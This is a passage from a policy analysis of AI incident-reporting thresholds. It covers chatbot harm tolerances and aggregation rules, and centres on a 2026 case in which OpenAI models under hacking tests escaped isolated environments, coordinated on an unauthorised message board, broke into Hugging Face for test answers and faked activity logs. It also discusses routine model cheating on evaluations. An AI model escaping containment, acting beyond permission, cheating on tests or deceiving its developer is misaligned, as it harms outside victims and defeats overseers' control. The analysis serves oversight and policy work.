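2. Is the system in scope?
3. Did a model give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a dangerous model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the related incidents together.
5. Has harm in any single category reached level 4 ("severe") on MIT's five-level scale? If so, escalate.
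6. Does containing the harm, or responding to its spread across borders, need international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems too? If so, send an alert.

The researchers applied the questions to ten incidents:

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
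| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised deepfakes of real people, at a peak of 6,700 images an hour | Escalate |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm among their users | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI | Escalate |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
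| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unknown | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The scheme worked best for distinct events with a clear cause, such as the hacking campaign. The researchers thought the military case might have been the most severe of the ten incidents, but they discarded it as out of scope. Their second question, as published, excludes no domain, so the rules need clarifying.

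The psychological harm and mass deepfake cases, mentioned earlier, caused the most trouble. Neither reached level 4 in any single category, even though people had died or gone to hospital in the first and authorities in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations in the second. According to the study's main finding, both escalated only because the harm crossed borders. Elsewhere, however, the study reports that the deepfakes met the severity test once assessors had added the images together, with a total at level 4 or 5. The difference matters because the second account would mean that adding up small harms is enough to fix the problem.

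Gomez and colleagues argue that MIT's scale suits tangible harm but has no good measure for distress, dependence or loss of dignity. They are right, but missing evidence about causes may be as big a part of the problem. On the closely related scale in the Delphi study, level 3 ends at 99 casualties. If chatbots did cause 5,400 extra suicides a year, the deaths would pass that limit in about a week, but a better scale would not help anyone show that chatbots had caused them.

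The researchers would also raise the severity level when victims are vulnerable. Nearly 10% of the recovered Grok images showed minors in sexual activities, yet the scale assigns them the same severity as images of adults. The case for an adjustment is strong for children, whose age investigators can often establish, but weaker for users a company's software has flagged as mentally ill, because many of those flags may be wrong.

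### When many harms count as one incident

A threshold for single incidents, like California's, can miss a harm that arrives in small pieces. The EU has a rule for this in DORA, its law on the digital resilience of banks and other financial firms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), firms must treat repeated incidents as one major incident if:

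- at least two have happened within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the test for a major incident

All but the smallest firms must check for this every month. The regulation requires both a shared cause and a shared six-month window, though Gomez and colleagues describe it as requiring either one.

An incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of six thresholds. A malicious break-in that could lead to data losses is enough by itself. The thresholds are:

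| Criterion | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of a service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of daily transactions |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, or a likely loss of clients or breach of regulations |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for critical functions |
| Geography | An impact in two or more EU countries |
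| Data | Damage to data that harms the business or its compliance with regulations |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

Suppose a large bank's payment app fails three times in four months, for an hour each time, because of the same software fault. Each failure affects 40,000 different clients and costs €40,000, which is below every threshold. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, so they cross two thresholds and the bank must report them.

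This rule stops a firm from avoiding its duty because the harm was spread over several incidents, but it doesn't solve the problem of standing harm. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania is well above 100,000, and newspapers have covered it. If a regulator counted those users as affected clients, ChatGPT would meet the test every week.

Gomez and colleagues adapt the rule to AI by allowing three kinds of shared cause: a technical component, such as the same model (within about 30 days); a type of use, such as companionship (60 days); or a behaviour that appears in several companies' models, such as flattery (90 days). A shared component is the best reason to add harms together, because fixing it would stop all of them. A shared type of use is a much weaker reason, since almost any two harms from companion chatbots would qualify. The time windows also seem short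 for slow harm. Two related incidents four months apart would count together under DORA but not under this scheme.

The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a good candidate for a single incident under the technical test, because it had one cause and clear dates, and OpenAI could end it by withdrawing the update. Years of conversations with many versions of ChatGPT are not one incident in the same sense, even if the total harm is greater.

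### Deciding whether AI contributed

Adding harms together is justified only if AI contributed to them. The EU's test, "directly or indirectly", is looser than California's "materially contribute", and Gomez and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice even covers deaths in which developers only suspect a causal link.

Statistics can establish that a chatbot causes deaths without identifying a single one. If it multiplies users' risk by *R*, the share of deaths among users that are in excess of the expected count is

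(*R* − 1) / *R*

With a 5% increase in risk, *R* is 1.05 and the share is 4.8%. So if nothing else is known about a death, the best estimate is a roughly 5% chance that it would not have happened without the chatbot. The share reaches 50% only when the risk doubles, which is why some American courts have looked for a doubling of risk in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Under that standard, a company whose chatbot caused 5,400 extra deaths a year could win every case that depended on statistics alone.

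The formula also understates a chatbot's role in deaths if the chatbot saves some users while harming others. Conversation logs can provide much better evidence about an individual case. If a user had a plan before opening ChatGPT, the chatbot may have made no difference. Logs that show it helping to write a suicide note or discouraging a call to a relative would suggest that it contributed to the death.

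Gomez and colleagues found it nearly impossible to determine for a single conversation whether a harm would have happened without AI. They suggest also asking whether a type of interaction produces harm at an unusual rate. Regulators could use the two tests for different duties. Evidence about rates should be enough to require a company to investigate or change its product, but blaming the company for a particular death should require evidence about that person. For initial reports, something like NHTSA's 30-second rule might work better than either test. A company could report any user's death it learns of, whatever the cause, if the user had discussed suicide with its chatbot in the previous week.

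### Tolerances for harm that never stops

A harm that is present wherever people use chatbots always counts as spreading across borders, the subject of the sixth question in the Arcadia scheme. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate standing harm only when it moves outside a tolerance (a range around its normal level). Banks already monitor fraud this way, since fraud never stops but a sudden jump in losses needs attention. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado likewise call for agreed baselines and an agreed rate or size of change.

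Under the proposal, companies would first agree on categories of harm and then measure them continuously. Regulators would set tolerances only after that. The first step is necessary because companies now measure different things. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which looked for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality. It found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, which count users instead of conversations and cover different problems. Gomez and colleagues themselves apply OpenAI's 0.07% figure to suicidal thoughts as well as psychosis and mania, although OpenAI gives a separate figure for suicidal planning.

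A test that looks only for changes too large to be chance, like the Poisson alarm, would not work at this scale. If 1.8 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, chance typically moves the total by only about 1,300 (√1,800,000). A small change to OpenAI's software could raise it by 1%, or 18,000 people, which is more than 13 times as much, so the alarm would sound constantly. A tolerance has to specify how large a change matters, and companies should run their old and new detection systems side by side whenever they switch. A regulator might require a report if the share stayed 10% above its baseline for four weeks. With 1.2 billion users, that would be 180,000 more people a week.

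The main objection to a tolerance based on current levels is that it would treat 1.8 million people a week as normal and allow almost 180,000 more without any report. A company that launched a dangerous product would start with a high baseline and might never have to escalate. Gomez and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that the published figures imply that developers already regard these rates as acceptable.

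Supporters of a public baseline argue that without one, companies will each choose a normal level of harm in private, by their own standards. This is a good reason to have a baseline, but it doesn't make the current level acceptable. Regulators should therefore separate the duty to escalate incidents from the duty to reduce harm. British chemical plants must reduce their risks as far as is reasonably practicable even when they are within the limit, and AI companies could have the same duty.

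A regulator could also lower the baseline as safeguards improve. If the share of harmful replies falls from 60% to 8%, a rise back to 20% should trigger escalation, even though that is far below the original level. But a company might improve its product more slowly if each improvement brought a stricter limit. Lowering the baseline on fixed dates, and by less than the full improvement, would reduce the incentive to delay.

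A tolerance per user also allows total harm to grow with the number of users. But a limit on the total number of distressed users would penalise popular chatbots, because many of those users would have been distressed anyway. The regulator needs to limit the distress that a chatbot adds, which OpenAI's figures don't show. A tolerance can show that harm is getting worse, but only a comparison, such as one made during a staged release, can show whether the starting level was already too high.

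## AI incidents that are serious although little harm followed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a distinct event with a known cause, and it did little damage. Chatbots, by contrast, may do a great deal of harm without any single identifiable event. The break-in is the best test so far of whether a severity threshold can include an event that matters mainly as a warning.

### What happened at Hugging Face

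OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and placed them in computing environments that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out and broke into parts of the company's own research systems. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack a real company.

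Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack log contained more than 17,000 events. The attackers were agents, many copies of the models that were each working on their own task. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had set up without permission, and that 700 joined the attack. The attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

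OpenAI had early signs of trouble but was slow to understand them:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, and testing later resumes |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were responsible |
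| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. The people in charge of the July 5 response did not know about the message board, although another team at the company had seen it about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

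### Why California's law may not have covered it

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, sets out the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

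1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

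The first three categories require actual harm, and the second concerns a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The legislature chose the harm requirement deliberately. The committee's analysis lists it among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns, and says that the amendments reduced some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If a thief steals a developer's most dangerous model, the developer has no duty under the first category until somebody gets hurt.

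Only the fourth category could apply to the Hugging Face break-in. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, Arnold and Llerena (2026) check the break-in against each element of that category. They conclude that it may meet one or more elements, but that it is much less clear that it meets all of them.

They offer two readings of the models' behavior. The models tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers after getting past its restrictions, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. An independent investigation published in late August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and the research group Redwood Research found that agents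 had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception considerably stronger.

The exclusion for evaluations has also caused disagreement. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

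The last element, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that an event with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI itself has since called the break-in a "warning shot" and said that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". California's definition of catastrophic risk includes evading a developer's control as one of the causes.

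Snow may therefore have been right given what was public on August 10, but his conclusion looks weaker after the reports of August 26. This points to a flaw in the law's design. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If discovery is dated to July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, a report would have been due by August 4, three weeks before the best public evidence of deception appeared. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection in general terms, arguing that reporting exists to produce such information and shouldn't depend on already having it.

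Requiring all three elements also narrows the category more than its wording suggests. If each element independently had a 70% chance of being satisfied, the chance of satisfying all three would be 34% (0.7³).

### How often models cheat

The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and cheating is common among AI models. METR reported earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Arnold and Llerena describe a model that was supposed to update a web app but took a screenshot of a fake version instead. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

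If a developer runs 100,000 tests a month and its models cheat in 1% of them, it would record 1,000 cases of cheating every month. If it had to report every case, a regulator would have trouble finding the few that mattered. The regulator would also learn little from the reports, because it is already well known that models cheat.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, or 22% of them. Yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

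(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A cheating rate means little without a description of the test conditions, including how hard the tasks were and how long the models could keep trying. A developer could halve the rate just by setting easier tests.

Break-ins at outside organisations are much rarer than cheating, but nobody knows how rare. In July, KQED asked how often models had misbehaved at companies that decided not to mention it, and noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any escapes from test environments. The public soon learned of several intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models, according to Mission Local, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. In November, the state government referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

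The German case matters for the base rate because it happened before the attack on Hugging Face, which an OpenAI spokesperson had called "an unprecedented incident" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The attack was unprecedented in scale, as far as anyone knows, but the expected number of break-ins like it had looked close to zero partly because companies had not found or published earlier ones. Companies have had more reason to search their records since July, so the rise in known cases can't show how fast the true number is growing.

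### What sets an intrusion apart from ordinary cheating

Four features might mark an event as more than routine misbehaviour: it affects a real outsider, the model gets past a barrier that the developer thought was secure, nobody authorised the action, and the developer is surprised. The Hugging Face break-in has all four, but most other cases have only some, so they show which features would work in a legal definition.

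The closest comparison is with Anthropic, whose models, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorised access to the live systems of outside organisations. Its cases clearly involved a real victim and no permission from the systems' owners. Whether they also had the other two features depends on how Anthropic had isolated its models and what it expected them to do.

| Event | Real outside victim | Got past a working barrier | No permission | Surprised the developer |
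|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Anthropic's models enter outside organisations' systems | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| An OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub, a public site for code | Not clearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos breaks out of an isolated system when a researcher asks it to | No | Yes | Partly, since it went further than asked | Partly |
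| A model gives METR a screenshot of a fake app | No | No | Yes | Hardly |

The barrier test can give a perverse result. Suppose a developer connects a test environment to the internet by mistake, and its model attacks a real company. If the law covered only models that defeated a working barrier, this developer would not have to report the attack, because there was no barrier to defeat, while a developer with good security would have to report its failures. A better test is whether the model reached somewhere the developer meant to keep it out of, even if no barrier was in place.

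Authorisation also needs a more careful definition. A developer that asks a model to hack a practice target has in one sense given it permission to hack, but if the model then attacks a real system, it does so without the permission of that system's owner. Only the owner's permission should count, because the owner bears the damage and because that permission is easier to establish than what the model believed. The model's belief still matters to researchers, since attacking a real company by mistake is a different fault from doing it knowingly. Some of OpenAI's agents did know what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and considered continuing anyway.

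Surprise is a good reason for a regulator to take an interest in an incident. Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, and they give unexpected events as one example. But surprise would work poorly as a legal condition for reporting. A developer that expected its models to misbehave would have less to report than one that hadn't thought about it, and each new break-in would surprise people less than the last. OpenAI was only partly surprised, since one of its teams had seen warning signs in May.

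Of the four criteria, a real victim is the easiest to verify, but requiring one would exclude the incident in which an OpenAI model posted to GitHub. Whether an escaped model harms anyone can depend on luck, such as which system it finds first.

The most workable definition would combine modified forms of two of these features. A developer would report any event in which its model either entered a system without the owner's permission or reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. This covers the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's intrusions and the post to GitHub. It excludes the fake screenshot and nearly all other cheating, and no one has to decide whether a model was being deceptive. The causal condition alone separates these cases, so the definition needs no minimum amount of harm.

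### How nuclear regulators rate a near miss

A definition like this identifies which events to report but not how serious each one is. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated near misses by estimating how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event is a "precursor" if this probability is at least one in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it is at least one in a thousand.

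Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two backup generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start, and a separate cooling pump with a 5% chance of failing. If the core is safe as long as any one of the three works, and they fail independently, the probability of core damage is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000, which makes the storm a precursor. If one generator was already out of service for repairs, the probability is

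0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one in 1,000, and the same storm is a significant precursor. In both cases the actual harm may be zero. INES also gives credit for the safety layers that remain, but it sorts near misses into a few broad levels, whereas this method shows that one event was 50 times as dangerous as the other.

When a fault lasts some time, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage over that period. The best-known example is Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the cooling water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The lining held and nobody was hurt, so a scale of actual harm would have rated the event zero. But the NRC estimated that the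 plant's problems had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000 over a year, which is six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

The NRC published its preliminary estimate for Davis-Besse in September 2004, two and a half years after the discovery. The delay was acceptable because the estimate doesn't determine whether a plant must report. American plants report a few hundred events a year under simpler rules, which list things like shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. Analysts then screen those reports for precursors and find only a small number.

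An earlier event at Davis-Besse shows why reporting alone isn't enough. In September 1977, a relief valve at the plant stuck open, and operators who misread the situation reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, the operators realised what was wrong after about 20 minutes, and there was no damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse elsewhere, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse event, they made a similar mistake when a similar valve stuck open, and the core partly melted. The signs an OpenAI team saw in May 2026 also did not reach the people who needed them.

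### What an AI version would need

An AI version would first need an equivalent of core damage. This could be California's figures for catastrophic risk, or a developer could choose an outcome such as a model running on outside computers where nobody can shut it down. Analysts would then list the safeguards that remained between the event and that outcome, and estimate how likely each was to fail.

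For the Hugging Face break-in, an analyst might guess that there was a 1-in-50 chance that the agents would have turned to something far more destructive, a 1-in-10 chance that Hugging Face would have failed to stop them, and a 1-in-20 chance that other companies would then have failed to contain the damage below $1 billion:

1/50 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/10,000

By the nuclear thresholds, this would be a precursor but not a significant one. But the inputs are invented, and nobody has data that would make them much better than guesses. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million, which is below the lowest threshold, to 1 in 10, which is a hundred times the highest.

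This multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which the behaviour of AI agents makes doubtful. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. But if the 700 attackers were all among the 1,200 agents that found the board, only about 42% stayed out. Even if ten such agents decided independently, the chance that all of them would refuse is about 0.02% (0.42¹⁰). In practice, the agents influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Refusals by individual agents can make an attack smaller, but they are a weak safeguard when one agent can persuade the others.

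Nuclear engineers can't rerun an accident, but AI developers can put the same model in a copy of the same situation thousands of times, with better isolation, and count how often it goes further. After the incident, OpenAI built a similar test, which measures how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it during the same hacking evaluation. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. A precursor calculation needs this kind of measurement of how well a safeguard works.

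Reruns are also limited because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, and because they can't measure how Hugging Face or any other victim would have responded. For now, conditional probabilities aren't precise enough to decide which incidents a company must report. They are better suited to ranking incidents already reported, so that investigators look at the worst first.

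### Reporting before harm

Arnold and Llerena argue that the government would learn little from a law that covers only incidents with deaths or huge losses. They would include model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. The timing of the Hugging Face case supports their argument. If California had required a report within 15 days of the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed, the report would have been due by about mid-June, roughly a month before the break-in. Even if the state had done nothing with it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and decide how serious it was, which is the step the company missed.

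One of the three main concerns of those who defend a high threshold is the burden on companies. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. But a first report under SB 53 is a tiny burden. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena consider the threshold "exceptionally high" for such a light duty, and the rule for balancing false alarms against misses supports them. With the invented figures used earlier, a short report is worth making if there is more than a 2% chance that the event is of the kind sought. Any real break-in by an AI model surely meets that standard.

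Another concern is that too many reports would overwhelm the office that receives them. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers all cheating, but a weak one if the rule covers only unauthorised entry and escapes. If the "dozens" of recent incidents came to 50 in six months, the office would receive about two reports a week. Developers could report ordinary cheating in a periodic summary instead. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Adding a table of cheating rates and a description of the tests to these summaries would take little work.

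The most important concern is that a reporting duty could discourage testing. A company could avoid having to report accidents during hacking tests by not testing its models for hacking. Arnold and Llerena describe a version of this problem. If a duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They propose minimum requirements for testing. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and file only a brief notice while they are still dealing with an incident.

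California has some of these protections. Incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and the state's yearly summary of them must be anonymous. California sets no minimum standard for testing, however, so a company could still respond to a stricter reporting duty by testing less thoroughly. But voluntary reporting also penalises honesty. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic looked worse than competitors that had disclosed nothing, although nobody could tell whether those competitors had safer models or had not reported their incidents. A reporting duty on every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

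Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders may examine. METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards or its investigation had worked. Their findings about the models are valuable, but readers can learn much less from them about why the company took so long to react.

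It is probably best to set a low threshold for a short confidential notice and a higher one for anything more burdensome, such as an outside investigation. The Arcadia Impact study describes a similar arrangement, in which a near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems leads to an alert instead of escalation. For the same reason, it makes sense for companies to pause internal tests quickly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping one test for a few hours is a minor disruption, so it is worth doing even when most alerts turn out to be mistakes.

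### California's response

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stricter law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that in August the company called for SB 53 to require that models be monitored for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might be unable to absorb costs that OpenAI could. That may be true of constant monitoring, which uses a lot of computing power, but it is hardly true of a short report, which is a reason to treat the two duties separately.

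On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Five days after the order, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named the people who would advise on it.

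The proposals came out on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them:

- The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
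- The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

A needless shutdown is far worse than a needless report, so the shutdown and reporting duties need different thresholds. If the state used the same definition of a serious incident for both, it would have to choose between too few reports and too many shutdowns. The summary doesn't specify what would count as an emergency.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Governments face the same evidence dilemma as developers, and the law is supposed to ease it by giving the state better information. The report recommends ensuring that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and it lists how to sort incident reports among the main choices the state has yet to make. Similarly, one of the findings in the text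 of SB 53 in AGORA is that timely reports should alert the authorities to emerging risks. By that standard, a definition that arguably misses the year's most informative incident has failed at its main task, even if officials applied it correctly.

On December 7, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced a bill, AB 1. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to cover that summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside large developers and could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

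The wider definition fixes the most obvious gap in SB 53. The 24-hour deadline is more debatable. Arnold and Llerena think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, could have a longer deadline so that staff can focus on containing them. A single short deadline makes sense if the first notice can be a few sentences long and the details can follow, but it would do harm if it required companies to establish the cause within a day, since OpenAI needed more than a month to publish a full account.

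A shorter deadline also doesn't help with incidents that a company fails to recognise, because the deadline doesn't start until somebody realises there is something to report. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in May without understanding what it meant. A definition based on plain facts, such as whether a model reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, would help here too. The staff could have applied it without knowing anything about deception or catastrophic risk.
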